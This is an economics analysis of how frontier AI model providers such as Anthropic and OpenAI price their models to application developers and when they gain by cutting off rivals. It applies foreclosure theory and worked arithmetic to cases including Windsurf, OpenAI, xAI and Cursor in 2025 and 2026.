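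Providers of closed models rarely raise list prices, so worse terms are more likely to appear as smaller discounts. According to The Information's *How Anthropic and OpenAI Are Fighting for Enterprise Spending*, Anthropic is strict about further discounts once business customers have used up their prepaid tokens, while OpenAI has been more flexible. The rate to compare is therefore the one that will apply after the prepaid tokens run out. The report is also evidence against severe hold-up, since a customer that dislikes Anthropic's renewal terms can turn to OpenAI, which is competing for its business.

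Customers can also have leverage over providers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, points out that Anthropic must pay for much of its computing regardless of demand, while many of its customers can cut their usage or leave with little or no notice. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile from a research firm, puts the total commitments at about $895.4 billion, of which $69.8 billion is due within a year. Anthropic had $13.8 billion in contracted revenue that it had not yet earned. It has responded by offering lower token rates to customers who sign multi-year contracts with non-cancellable minimum spending. Such a contract can protect a developer from price rises, but token prices usually fall, and the developer gives up the threat to leave.

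### Charging different customers different prices

Caps differ between developers. A coding tool whose customers insist on the best model might have a cap of 35, and a translation tool a cap of 17. Suppose serving either costs the provider 5. At a single price of 35, the provider sells only to the coding tool and earns 30. At 17, it sells to both and earns 24, so it would choose 35. If it can charge each customer its own cap, it earns 42.

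The coding tool pays 35 whether the provider sets its best single price or two separate prices, so separate prices do not hurt it here. With three translation tools instead of one, the provider's best single price would be 17, which would earn it 48. The coding tool would then save 18 a month, but it would lose that saving if the provider could charge separate prices. Developers that need the best model thus benefit when there are many less demanding customers, as long as the provider cannot tell them apart.

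Providers can distinguish customers who can pay more from those who can pay less by negotiating discounts, or by offering models at different prices and letting customers choose. Sacra lists Anthropic's Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, Opus 5.5 at $4 and $20, and Fable 5.1 at $10 and $50. A translation company picks Sonnet, so Anthropic doesn't need to ask how much it could pay.

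Some price differences only reflect cost. Anthropic charges five times as much for output as for input on its Opus models, and OpenAI charges six times as much on its Sol and Luna models. PitchBook's *Anthropic is winning on value not price* (2026) explains that a model reads a prompt in one parallel pass but needs another pass through the whole model for each token it writes. Two developers who pay different amounts for the same number of tokens may just have different mixes of input and output.

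### When the provider copies the application

A provider can also reduce a developer's profit without changing the price of the model. It can see from its billing records which applications are growing, then build similar ones.

Suppose a developer sells its application for 100 a month, the most customers will pay. It pays 17 for the model and 8 for everything else, and keeps 75. The provider then launches a copy that customers value at 90 and sells it for 50. Customers who buy the copy are 40 better off, so the developer has to cut its price to 60 to keep them, which leaves it with 35. If the application cost 500 to build, the developer now needs more than fourteen months to earn that back instead of less than seven. The 40 it lost goes to its customers, while the provider still collects 17. The provider gains only if customers switch to the copy or if the threat of copying persuades the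 developer to accept worse terms.

Users gain at first when a provider copies an application, but developers who expect to be copied may not build the next one. If the provider priced its copy barely above the cost of the tokens it uses, that would be a margin squeeze, which needs a separate test.

A provider that copies a developer's product can lose that developer's spending if the developer can switch to another provider. Spellbook, which sells contract-review software to lawyers, moved much of its model spending to OpenAI after Anthropic entered its market with Claude for Legal, according to a November 2026 *Forbes* report that Sacra cites. Such departures hurt Anthropic less than they would have in 2025, when two customers supplied 24% of its revenue, because its revenue is now spread more widely across customers.

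### What has happened to prices

In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year, halving roughly every three months. Other estimates vary widely with the test and the score. *The Price of Progress* (2025) quotes estimates from about 3-fold a year on one mathematics competition to between 10-fold and 1,000-fold for token prices at various levels of performance.

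The list price of the newest model has fallen far less, with Fable 5.2 only 20% cheaper than Fable 5.1. A developer with a fixed task, such as tagging customer emails, can get nearly all of the 13-fold price fall if it switches models when a cheaper one passes its test. A developer that always needs the newest model gets a better model each time, at a slightly lower price per token but sometimes with more tokens per task. The outside-option rule explains the difference. Older and cheaper models soon tag emails as well as the leader's model does, so the leader's cap for that task falls to about what those models cost. At the frontier, the leader can keep its cap high as long as each new model adds value that the others haven't matched.

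Anthropic's revenue gives a rough idea of how far its prices fell. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that cheaper new models and contract discounts reduced revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, against third-quarter revenue of $17 billion. That amounts to a price fall of 3% to 4% in one quarter, far less than a halving. This fits the idea that most of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who keep buying the newest models. The figure may leave out customers who moved to a cheaper tier, and it combines price cuts for everyone with discounts for a few.

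Customers used their alternatives in 2026. In July, *Microsoft is reportedly ditching OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models* (Wheatley, 2026) described a plan by Microsoft to cut costs by using its own models. *Anthropic Customers Switch to Cheaper Models Ahead of IPO* (PYMNTS, 2026) covered a similar report in August about customers choosing cheaper options than Anthropic's most powerful model. OpenAI was cutting its API prices aggressively at the time. PitchBook cautions that a price cut comes out of the provider's gross margin, and so may be a subsidy, unless better hardware or fuller use of the machines pays for it. A developer may not be able to rely on a subsidised price as a lasting outside option.

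Anthropic's growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, attributes this mainly to Anthropic's models becoming less attractive relative to OpenAI's, though he mentions claims that usage dips in the summer. If he is right, even the provider with the largest share of enterprise spending loses sales quickly when the quality gap narrows. But 144% quarterly growth was never going to last, so the slowdown alone is weak evidence of this.

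### What providers earn

A provider's gross margin is the share of revenue left after paying the cost of serving customers. A high gross margin doesn't prove that the provider is capturing its customers' profits, though people often treat it as proof. Gross margin compares the price with the provider's cost, whereas capture depends on how close the price is to the developer's cap. A provider that charges 17 for a service costing 5 has a gross margin of 71%. If the developer's cap is 17, the provider has taken all it could, but if the cap is 35, it could have charged 18 more.

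Training costs also make capture harder to judge. If ten developers each pay 17, the provider has 120 left after serving them. It might spend all of that on training its next model and report no profit. The developers have still paid as much as if the 120 had gone to shareholders, so a provider can capture their profits while reporting an operating loss. A high gross margin doesn't prove capture either, since a provider that charged only 5, the cost of serving each developer, could never pay for another model.

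Anthropic's gross margin for the first half of 2026 is uncertain. Kahn puts the cost of serving tokens at $2.4 billion, which implies a gross margin of about 85% on revenue of $16.3 billion. He also reports $9.7 billion of computing and infrastructure costs for research, which would bring the total to $12.1 billion. Sacra's figures imply that Anthropic spent only about $8.9 billion on all computing in those six months, so the two sources must classify some costs differently. Even if the whole $8.9 billion had gone on serving customers, 45% of revenue would have been left. The true margin on tokens probably lies between 45% and 85%, before other costs such as customer support. Developers as a group therefore pay well above the cost of serving them.

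Much of that money goes to Anthropic's own suppliers. Computing and infrastructure took 58% of revenue in the third quarter, up from 48% in the second. Rijo quotes Anthropic attributing its $567 million operating loss to $5.0 billion of computing bought at short notice, which costs much more than computing under its long contracts, and a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. The outside-option rule worked against Anthropic in the short-notice purchases, because it needed capacity quickly and had few alternatives. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on computing and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the quarter, compared with $433 million for all of 2023.

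Several large figures in the prospectus have little to do with whether Anthropic captures its customers' profits. Its net loss for the first nine months was $104.0 billion, but $94.3 billion of that came from revaluing convertible notes and similar financing as the company's value rose. Its net revenue retention of about 900% means that customers from a year earlier now spend roughly nine times as much. Because token prices are falling, that growth must come mostly from heavier use, and customers who felt exploited would be unlikely to increase their use so much.

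Adjusted operating margin, which leaves out stock-based pay and the donation charges, is more informative. It was 19% in the second quarter and 15% in the third. Those are decent margins for a company that is also paying to train new models, but lower than one would expect from a provider that could charge every developer its cap. A better sign of capture would be a margin that stayed high after rivals caught up in quality, or that rose as developers finished building on the model. Anthropic's margin fell in the quarter when its rivals gained ground, though the expensive computing explains much of the fall.

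### What application companies keep

Outsiders have to infer the gross margins of most coding tools, because the makers are private companies or parts of larger ones. The calculation is simple. If a subscriber pays $20 a month, uses $14 of tokens and costs $1 to host, the gross margin is 25%.

A thin margin like that has several possible causes, and only some of them involve the provider. Suppose the provider halves its token price. If the subscriber does the same amount of work, the margin rises to 60%. If the subscriber gives the tool twice as much to do, the margin returns to 25% and the subscriber receives the whole benefit. If a competing tool forces the subscription down to $13, the margin is 38% and the customer still gets most of the gain. An analyst with a developer's accounts should therefore look at the months after a price cut. If the margin does not recover, the money has gone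 to users through heavier use or lower prices. If the provider is capturing the profit, the margin falls because the developer's rate per token for the same quality has risen or because a discount has ended.

The price SpaceX paid for Cursor is indirect evidence that model providers won't necessarily capture the profits of the businesses built on them. *SpaceX makes its $60bn Cursor takeover official* (Dina, 2026) reports an all-share deal that valued Cursor's maker at $60 billion. SpaceX would probably not have paid that much if Cursor's profits were certain to go to its supplier, which was mainly Anthropic. Cursor also had an alternative to Anthropic's models in its own Composer 2.5, which is built on Kimi K2.5, an open-weight Chinese model.

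But SpaceX sells models too. It can move Cursor's users onto Grok and save the markup that Cursor was paying to other providers. The two companies had also been training models together since April. Part of the $60 billion was probably for these advantages, and a buyer with no model of its own might have offered much less. The price is good evidence that Cursor's customers were worth a lot to a model provider, but weaker evidence that Cursor could have kept that value as an independent company.

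## Working out whether a provider gains by excluding a rival

A provider that sells applications could refuse to supply its model to competing businesses. It would then lose the money those businesses pay for the model, so refusing makes sense only if it brings in more than that elsewhere. In the 1970s Robert Bork, Richard Posner and other Chicago School scholars argued that a monopolist usually would not gain this way, because a chain of production contains only one monopoly profit and a company that controls an essential input can already collect all of it through the input's price.

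### One profit to take

Suppose an application is worth 100 a month to each user. Each developer spends 20 per user on everything except the model, and serving the model costs the provider 10. If only one provider sells a suitable model and several developers compete, it can charge them 80. The developers then sell at 100 and break even, while the provider earns 70. If the provider shut them out and sold the application itself, it would collect 100, spend 30 and earn the same 70.

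Now one developer builds a better version, worth 120. The provider can raise that developer's price to 100 and earn 90. If it excludes the developer to protect its own application, it earns 20 a month less from each user. On this argument, a provider should welcome good applications, whoever makes them.

The argument also applies to a provider that is only somewhat ahead. If developers can use the earlier rival model, which cost them 15 and made the application worth 80, the leader can charge them at most 35 for its own model and earn 25. If the leader sold its own application instead, users could still buy the one built on the rival model for 35 and be 45 better off. The leader could then charge at most 55, and after costs of 30 it would again earn 25. Its lead is worth 25 per user, which it can collect only once, whether it sells the model or the application.

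Riordan (2005), in *Competitive Effects of Vertical Integration*, reviews the assumptions behind this result. The main ones are:

- The provider can name a price, and developers accept anything that covers their costs.
- The provider can commit itself not to undercut the price it has agreed with one developer by selling more cheaply to another.
- Each user needs a fixed amount of the model.
- Nothing outside the market limits the model's price.
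- Excluding a developer today has no effect on who can sell models tomorrow.

The assumption of a fixed amount clearly fails for AI. When the token price rises, a developer can send easy requests to a cheaper model, shorten its prompts or store more of its input. The provider then collects less than 70, because each price rise reduces the amount it sells. If it owned the application, it could decide how much of its model to use, which gives it a reason to enter the application market. Riordan notes that how this entry would affect users' prices is hard to predict without detailed information about the industry.

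Economists have since worked out what happens when the other assumptions fail. In its background paper for Jean Tirole's Nobel Prize (2014), the committee credited him with successfully challenging the view that a company cannot profitably extend a monopoly through vertical integration. Farrell and Weiser (2003), in *Modularity, Vertical Integration, and Open Access Policies*, urged regulators to use both the Chicago argument and the later work when deciding whether to mandate open access.

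### A supplier that cannot promise to keep prices high

Hart and Tirole (1990) showed in *Vertical Integration and Market Foreclosure* that even a sole supplier may be unable to collect the monopoly profit from independent buyers, because each buyer worries that another will get a better deal.

Suppose two developers sell identical applications and have no costs beyond the model. At a price of 130 nobody subscribes, and each cut of 1 brings in one more user. Serving a user costs the provider 10. The most profitable price is 70, which attracts 60 users and yields a total profit of 3,600. The provider could capture all of that profit by selling each developer enough access for 30 users and charging the developer 2,100, which is all the revenue those users would bring in.

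Once the first developer has agreed to pay 2,100 for access for 30 users, the provider can gain by secretly selling the second enough access for 45 users instead of 30. With 75 users in total, the price falls to 55. The second developer now takes in 2,475, so it can pay the provider 375 more than before, and the 15 extra users cost the provider only 150. The first developer takes in 1,650, less than the 2,100 it paid. Developers who foresee this will not pay 2,100. In Hart and Tirole's solution, each developer buys access for 40 users and the price settles at 50.

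The problem grows with the number of developers. Applying the same rule to more of them gives these figures:

| Developers supplied | Price to users | Users | Provider's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 60 | 3,600 |
| 2 | 50 | 80 | 3,200 |
| 9 | 22 | 108 | 1,296 |

A provider with nine such customers could nearly triple its profit by supplying only one of them, or by buying one and refusing the rest. Users would then pay 70 instead of 22. *A Primer on Foreclosure* (Rey and Tirole, 2006) describes this as restoring market power that the supplier could not otherwise use, and adds that the motive to exclude is stronger when the applications are close substitutes. A supplier whose contracts are all public can already use its market power, because no developer has to worry that a rival will secretly get better terms.

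Some of these conditions hold for frontier models. Providers negotiate discounts privately, and many developers sell similar products. But developers buy tokens as users arrive and rarely have to pay in advance for a fixed number of users, so a late discount to a rival hurts them less. Coding assistants and legal tools also differ from one another more than the applications in the example.

Competition from other models limits the theory further. Riordan points out that if several suppliers are equally efficient, there is no monopoly to restore, so only the leader has this motive. Hart and Tirole found that an integrated leader facing a weaker supplier would still sell rivals the amount the weaker supplier would have sold, but at a slightly lower price. So where good substitutes exist, the theory predicts continued supply at a high price, and a complete refusal needs another explanation.

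Laboratory tests partly support the theory. In experiments by Stephen Martin, Hans-Theo Normann and Christopher Snyder, people played one supplier and two buyers. According to Rey and Tirole, total output stayed close to the monopoly level when offers were public or the supplier owned a buyer, and was often higher when offers were secret. But a supplier that didn't own a buyer had to share the profit, because players often rejected offers that left them very little.

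### Raising a rival's costs

A provider may gain from making its competitors' inputs more expensive, even if they can still buy them. Riordan traces one version of this strategy to Steven Salop and David Scheffman. An integrated company buys so much of a scarce input that the price rises for everyone, but it suffers less than its rivals because it supplies part of its own needs. A model provider with its own chips could in principle do this by renting so much computing capacity that costs rise for the companies that host open-weight models. Providers need computing capacity anyway, so heavy buying is not evidence of such a plan.

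*Equilibrium Vertical Foreclosure* (Ordover, Saloner and Salop, 1990) analyses a different version, in which an integrated supplier withdraws from the market and the remaining suppliers face less competition. Say two companies sell equally good models at their cost of 10, and a third sells a model at 10 that makes an application worth 20 less. Neither of the first two makes a profit on model sales. If one of them stops selling to independent developers, the other can raise its price to 30 before they switch to the third. The company that withdrew loses no profit, and its own application now competes against rivals whose costs are 20 higher.

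The plan is weak because the withdrawn supplier would be tempted to come back. If the remaining supplier charged 30, the withdrawn one could offer its model at 29 and earn 19 per user. If the remaining supplier expects that, it has no reason to raise its price, and the plan fails. Riordan lists ways around this problem. A company can build a reputation for never supplying competitors, or design its product so that it does not work with theirs. Independent developers may also avoid the company even if it does not refuse to supply them, because they expect it to favour its own application. Its rivals in the model market then face less competition and can charge more.

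Developers can respond by building their own models, as Cursor did. They can also buy from the integrated supplier at a high price, which Riordan calls making "a deal with the devil". If the supplier earns 20 on each of a developer's customers, it loses that 20 whenever it wins one of them for its own application. It therefore competes less aggressively, and users pay more for both products.

A provider's withdrawal raises prices more when fewer suppliers remain. Losing one closed provider should change little for tasks that many open-weight models can handle, but the effect would be larger for work that only two or three closed models do well. Ordover and colleagues' original setting also includes suppliers that sell no applications, whereas each of the main American providers sells some. The remaining suppliers may therefore have reasons to refuse the same developer, which would hurt it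 more than a higher price.

### Stopping a customer from becoming a competitor

A successful application can give its developer the money, users and experience to build a model. Riordan describes work by Dennis Carlton and Michael Waldman in which an incumbent excludes a company from the application market to keep it from entering the model market later.

In the example with the better application, the provider earns 90 per user this year if it gives the developer access. If the developer then launches an equally good model, competition cuts the provider's profit next year to zero. If the provider excludes the developer, it earns 70 per user in both years. Exclusion therefore costs the provider 20 per user this year but may preserve 70 per user of profit next year.

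Whether exclusion is profitable depends on the chance that access leads to a competing model that exclusion would have prevented. Over two years, exclusion is profitable if that chance is above 44%. If the provider would lose four later years of profit instead of one, the threshold falls to 28%. A provider that expects to stay in the business for a long time can therefore gain by excluding even a developer that probably won't become a competitor.

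Whinston's *Tying, Foreclosure, and Exclusion* (1989) identifies a related motive in the application market itself. A company ties two products when it sells one only together with the other, as a provider would by offering its best model only inside its own application. Whinston showed that tying can take enough sales from rivals to change the structure of the tied market, if only a few companies compete there. Rey and Tirole compare this to predatory pricing, because the company gives up profit now in the hope of driving rivals out and recovering the money later.

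Some application developers become model makers. Cursor trained its own model and now belongs to a company that sells frontier models. But it started from an open-weight model and never had a closed provider's weights, so no closed provider could have stopped it by withholding them. Excluding Cursor could still have worked by taking away the subscription revenue that paid for the training. Nobody outside the companies knows how much difference that would have made.

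### A limit on the price of the model

A company that cannot charge what its input is worth may try to make the profit on its own application instead, by excluding rivals. If a law capped the model's price at 40 in the first example, the provider would earn 30 on each user of an independent application, and competing developers would sell at 60. By refusing to supply them, the provider could sell its own application at 100 and earn 70 on each user. It would still refuse if an independent application were worth 120, because the cap would keep it from sharing in the extra value. Rey and Tirole note that regulated access prices may lead the owner of a bottleneck to delay or degrade a rival's connection for this reason.

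A study of American railroads by Curtis Grimm, Clifford Winston and Carol Evans may reflect the same effect. They looked at routes on which one railroad controlled the first stretch and several competed on the second. Shippers did significantly better where there was more competition on the second stretch. If the single-profit argument were right, that competition would not have mattered to them, because the monopolist would have taken all the profit on the first stretch. Riordan suggests that regulation may have kept the monopolist's rates down, or that the monopolist could not simply dictate terms to the other railroads.

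No law caps the price of frontier models, but a uniform list price can have a similar effect. In the earlier example of separate prices, a coding tool would have paid up to 35 for the model and a translation tool 17. If the provider charges everyone 17, it leaves 18 with the coding tool. It could try to collect that 18 by selling its own coding tool, but independent tools would undercut it if they could still buy the model for 17, so it has a motive to cut them off. Private discounts and models at several prices reduce this motive because they let the provider charge coding tools more.

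### The arithmetic of a refusal

Competition authorities reviewing a merger between a supplier and one of its customers ask whether the merged company could raise prices or worsen its terms, whether it would profit from doing so, and whether competition would suffer substantially, according to *Mind the vGUPPI! A new approach to vertical mergers in local markets* by the economics consultancy Oxera. The International Competition Network (2024), an association of competition authorities, recommends using market shares, profit margins and diversion ratios to help answer these questions. A diversion ratio is the share of customers leaving one product who switch to a particular other product.

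Only the second question needs arithmetic. Let each of a developer's customers bring the provider 20 a month in profit on model sales, and let each customer of the provider's own application bring it 60. If the provider cuts the developer off, it loses 20 on every one of the developer's customers, including those who stay with the developer, because the developer moves all its work to another model. It gains 60 on each customer who moves to its own application. A refusal therefore pays only if more than a third of the developer's customers make that move. In general,

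share who leave × diversion ratio > profit on model sales ÷ profit on own application.

If the developer has a good substitute for the provider's model, perhaps 10% of its customers leave, and 60% of those choose the provider's application. The provider then wins 6% of the developer's customers, so for each original customer it gains 3.6 and loses 20. Without a substitute, the developer's application stops working and all its customers leave. If 60% of them choose the provider's application, the provider gains 36 per original customer, or 16 after subtracting the loss of 20.

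| Customers who leave | Of those, share moving to the provider's application | Gain | Loss | Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 3.6 | 20 | −16.4 |
| 50% | 60% | 18 | 20 | −2 |
| 100% | 30% | 18 | 20 | −2 |
| 100% | 60% | 36 | 20 | +16 |

The result depends heavily on the profit from model sales. If competition cuts it from 20 to 3, the refusal in the top row becomes profitable, by 0.6. This doesn't necessarily mean that cheap models make exclusion more likely, because profits on model sales fall when good substitutes appear, and those substitutes also let the developer keep its customers. An analyst who lowers the profit figure should usually also lower the estimate of how many customers the developer would lose.

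A provider whose computing capacity is full loses very little by refusing a developer, because it can sell that developer's share to someone else. Hart and Tirole found that suppliers with too little capacity may integrate with a buyer so that the scarce supply goes to that buyer. Anthropic paid $5.0 billion for computing at short notice in the third quarter of 2026, which suggests that its capacity was tight. Serving one more developer in that quarter may have earned it much less than its average margin.

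### Worse terms can pay when a refusal does not

A provider that raises the price it charges a rival developer keeps most of its model sales. Suppose that, for every 100 of the developer's customers, a price rise of 1 per customer leads the developer to move 4% of its work to other models and lose one customer. The provider earns 1 more on each of the remaining 95 and loses 20 on each of the other five, so it is worse off by 5. A provider without its own application would therefore leave the price alone. A provider with one would also gain, on average, 60% of the lost customer, worth 36, and come out 31 ahead.

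Delay can work in the same way. If the provider gives its own application a new model several months early, the developer may stay on the old one and keep paying for it. If 10% of the developer's customers leave and 60% of those move to the provider's application, the provider gains 3.6 per original customer and loses only 2. With the same movement of customers, a refusal was very costly. Delay fails if another provider has an equally good new model, because the developer can take all its work there.

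Having its own application also strengthens the provider's position in negotiations. If talks with the developer break down and a quarter of the developer's customers would move to the provider, the provider gains 15 and loses 20 for each customer the developer had. The provider would still rather reach a deal, but a breakdown now costs it 5 per customer instead of 20. If the two sides split the gains from a deal equally, the price rises by half of that 15 difference, or 7.5 per customer. Riordan explains that an integrated supplier can get better terms this way without refusing anyone, so a developer that has never lost access may still be paying a higher price because of the threat.

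Refusing one developer may also lead others to move work elsewhere. If a refusal gains the provider 16 for each of a developer's 100 customers, its total gain is 1,600. But if its other developers have 1,000 customers between them and respond by moving 8% of their work to other providers, it loses 1,600, which cancels the gain. Rey and Tirole use a similar argument to explain why AT&T gave up its equipment business in 1995. The regional telephone companies were major buyers of that equipment and were about to compete with AT&T's phone service. They might have bought elsewhere for fear that AT&T would favour itself, and separating the business removed that fear.

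### What users can gain from integration

Owning both the model and the application can also lower prices, because two separate companies with market power each add a markup. Suppose a single developer buys from a single provider in the market where each price cut of 1 brings in one more user. The provider charges 70 for the model, the developer adds 30, and the application has 30 users at a price of 100. The provider earns 1,800 and the developer 900. If they merge, the most profitable price is 70, which doubles the number of users to 60. The merged company earns 3,600, more than the 2,700 the two earned separately, and users pay less.

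The provider could also remove the double markup without a merger, by selling tokens at cost and charging a fixed fee for access. The developer would then choose a price of 70 by itself. Riordan's review suggests that such contracts work less well when the provider cannot tell how much the developer earns. Developers mostly pay by the token, which makes a double markup possible, though volume discounts bring the price of extra use closer to cost. Where many developers compete, their markup is already small, so there is less to remove.

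Integration can also encourage investment. A developer may hesitate to build heavily around a model if it expects the provider to worsen the terms later, and a provider may hesitate to develop features that only one application needs. Hart and Tirole accept that mergers made to solve this problem can increase competition and lower prices. Common ownership also lets the two teams share results and design the model and the application for each other. SpaceX and Cursor were training models together before SpaceX completed its purchase.

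Xu and colleagues modelled what users gain and lose when a provider and a developer merge. The merged company pays no fee to itself, so it invests more in adapting the application. But in the main version of the model, it must keep using its own AI model, even if a competitor's would be cheaper to adapt. Merging raises joint profit, users' benefits and total welfare if experience with the provider's AI model makes later work on it much cheaper, but can lower all three if experience saves little.

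With the paper's illustrative values, if experience doesn't reduce the cost of later adaptation, an independent developer puts 3.1 units of effort into its application in the first period. In the second, it switches to the competitor and puts in 14.1 units, because the fee is lower and the new model is easier to adapt. The merged company puts in 6.25 units in each period, so its users get a better product at first and a worse one later. Experience would have to cut the cost of later adaptation by about 56% for the merged company to match the independent developer's 14.1 units.

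Xu and colleagues also let the merged company use a competitor's model for part of its work, and found that this raised welfare. A practical test of a merger is therefore whether the application still offers other companies' models and whether its users choose them. No one has yet measured how much experience lowers costs. The researchers suggest giving teams with different amounts of experience the same new task and comparing what it costs them to reach the same quality.

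Jonathan Barnett, a law professor at the University of Southern California, makes a broader case for close ties between AI companies in *A "Minority Report" on Antitrust Policy in the Generative AI Ecosystem* (2026). He argues that large technology companies supply money and computing while smaller ones supply new models and applications. Most of the partnerships are not exclusive, so a model developer can work with several large companies at once. He concludes that the deals lower the cost of entry and sees little basis for antitrust action at this stage. He also lists former leaders, such as Nokia and BlackBerry, that lost their markets quickly.

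His evidence mainly concerns investments and partnerships, and it stops at the end of 2025. The argument applies less well to SpaceX's purchase of Cursor, because a company owned by one supplier is in a different position from a partner with several. Stucke and Ezrachi draw the opposite conclusion from the history of digital markets. Google, Meta and Amazon have kept their main markets despite years of litigation and new regulation, and they think it is much easier to keep a market open than to reopen it. Both sides accept that integration sometimes helps and sometimes harms, so they disagree partly about whether it is worse to restrict integration that helps or to allow integration that harms.

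In a consultation on its merger rules, the CMA, the UK's competition authority, said that it counts a merger's efficiencies only when verifiable evidence supports them. It also said that it is likely to give more weight to documents written in the ordinary course of business. An internal plan to cut an application's price after a merger would therefore probably count for more than a forecast prepared for the regulator.

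### Evidence from other industries

Studies of vertical integration have found both kinds of effect, sometimes in the same industry. Riordan and Rey and Tirole review several of them.

- In American cable television, operators that owned channels were less likely to carry rival ones, but they also sold more subscriptions.
- In petrol, an integrated refiner charged higher wholesale prices in cities where it competed more with independent stations.
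- In cement and concrete, prices tended to fall and quantities to rise as local markets became more integrated.
- In British brewing, Guinness's share price rose when the authorities moved against brewers that owned pubs. Guinness owned none, so investors apparently thought that integration had been hurting it. Another study found that separating pubs from brewers softened competition.

The cable result is the most useful for judging AI companies. Integration can make a provider's application cheaper and more popular while also giving its rivals worse access. A lower price therefore doesn't rule out exclusion, and a refusal to supply a rival doesn't prove that users are worse off overall.

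Hart and Tirole would look hardest at mergers involving companies that are large or efficient compared with their rivals, or that used to do a lot of business with outsiders. The purchase of Cursor fits the second description, because Cursor had been buying models from several of SpaceX's competitors. Those suppliers can lose a customer even if no developer loses access to a model. Anthropic, by contrast, built Claude Code itself and so added a product to the market. Riordan presumes that integration through new investment raises no competitive concern, because it usually expands the market. That presumption covers the launch of Claude Code, but not how Anthropic later treats the developers it competes with.

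### Filling in the numbers for coding tools

Public data give only rough values for the refusal formula, but market shares give a first estimate of the diversion ratio. In early 2026 Cursor, GitHub Copilot and Claude Code had roughly equal shares. If they had made up the whole market and users leaving Cursor had chosen between the other two in proportion to their shares, half would have gone to Claude Code. With the 20 and 60 above, cutting off Cursor would then have been profitable for Anthropic only if more than two-thirds of Cursor's users had left. If each tool had instead held a quarter of the market, the diversion ratio would have been a third, and Anthropic could at best have broken even.

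The 20 and 60 are invented, and a subscription gives a more realistic comparison. The earlier subscriber paid a developer $20 a month, used $14 of tokens and cost $1 to host. If half of the token price is margin, the provider earns $7 from that user. If it sold its own application at the same price, it would collect $20, spend $7 on serving the tokens and $1 on hosting, and earn $12. To be profitable, a refusal would need to move more than 58% of the developer's users to the provider's application, because the provider already earns most of that $12 through tokens. At a diversion ratio of one half, the provider would earn less than it does now even if every user left the developer.

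These estimates leave out any long-term gain from stopping a future competitor, and any sales lost because other developers fear being refused too. They also assume that serving one of its own subscribers costs the provider no more than serving one of a developer's. The least certain number is the share of users who would leave an application after it changed models. Developers could estimate this share from cancellations after their past model changes, and a regulator could ask the provider for the forecasts it made before refusing to supply a developer.

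## Judging a cut-off: the refusals of 2025 and 2026

No provider has published the forecasts it made before refusing a customer, but there is a public record of the refusals. Between June 2025 and January 2026, Anthropic withdrew Claude from three customers, and in August 2026 OpenAI told a fourth customer that it would stop supplying its models. Six questions help in judging such cases.

1. Who lost access? A developer that sells a product built on the model can lose its customers. A company whose engineers merely use the model loses a tool.
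2. How much notice did the customer get, compared with the time it needs to adapt to another model?
3. What reason did the provider give, and did the refusal end when the reason did?
4. What did the provider sell in competition with the customer?
5. Where did the customer go instead?
6. What did it lose in users, quality or money?

| Customer, provider and date | Notice | Provider's competing products | Replacement | What happened next |
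|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windsurf, by Anthropic, June 2025 | Under five days | Claude Code | Claude from other hosts, Gemini | Access restored in July 2025 |
| OpenAI, by Anthropic, August 2025 | None reported | Claude, Claude Code | Its own models | Anthropic promised access for testing |
| xAI's staff, by Anthropic, January 2026 | None reported | Claude, Claude Code | Grok, other models in Cursor | xAI's new parent bought Cursor |
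| Cursor, by OpenAI, August 2026 | 76 days | Codex | Claude, Gemini, Grok | New agreement in December 2026 |

### Windsurf and the reported takeover

Windsurf made a coding tool much like Cursor. In the spring of 2025 several news outlets reported that OpenAI was negotiating to buy the company for about $3 billion. In early June Varun Mohan, Windsurf's chief executive, wrote on X that Anthropic had cut nearly all of Windsurf's direct capacity for the Claude 3 models with less than five days' notice, although Windsurf had wanted to pay for the full capacity. Windsurf had also lacked direct access to Claude 4 when Anthropic released it in May.

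Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave two reasons in an interview with TechCrunch that week. Anthropic was short of computing power and wanted to keep it for customers it expected to work with for a long time, and it would be "odd" to be selling Claude to OpenAI. These reasons are hard to separate, because a company short of capacity has to turn someone away, and a customer that may soon belong to a rival is an obvious choice. A shortage alone doesn't make the refusal innocent either. As the refusal arithmetic showed, a provider whose machines are full loses almost nothing by dropping one customer, so a shortage makes it cheaper to act against a rival.

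Later events suggest that Anthropic cut off Windsurf more because of its prospective owner than because of a shortage of computing power. OpenAI's bid collapsed in July, Google hired Mohan and part of his team, and Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, bought the rest of the company. Cognition then announced that Windsurf had full access to Claude again. Anthropic may have found more computing power in those six weeks, but the change of owner fits the timing better.

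Windsurf coped by buying access to Claude through other companies that host it, promoting Google's Gemini at a discount, and asking users on its free plan to bring their own Claude API keys. Anthropic could not easily block access through other hosts, because cloud companies resell its models to thousands of businesses. How many users Windsurf lost is unknown. It had only five days to adapt, compared with six weeks in the earlier switching example, so the damage would probably have been much worse without other hosts.

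### Refusing a rival's own engineers

On August 1, 2025, WIRED reported that Anthropic had ended OpenAI's access to the Claude API. OpenAI had connected Claude to its internal tools and was comparing it with its own models on coding, writing and safety questions. An Anthropic spokesman said OpenAI's use of Anthropic's coding tools violated Anthropic's terms. OpenAI replied that testing competitors' models is normal practice and that Anthropic could still use OpenAI's API. Anthropic said it would still allow access for benchmarking and safety tests.

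OpenAI sold nothing built on Claude, so Anthropic had no application customers to win by cutting off OpenAI's access. At most, Anthropic could hope to slow a rival's work on models, but OpenAI released GPT-5 within days.

The third refusal went through an intermediary, Cursor. In January 2026, engineers at xAI, the company that makes Grok, found that they could no longer use Claude in Cursor. xAI co-founder Tony Wu wrote in a leaked memo that, according to Cursor, this was a new Anthropic policy towards all its major competitors. Cursor's other customers kept Claude. Anthropic had thus decided which of Cursor's customers could use its model, and Cursor had to sell xAI a worse product than it sold everyone else.

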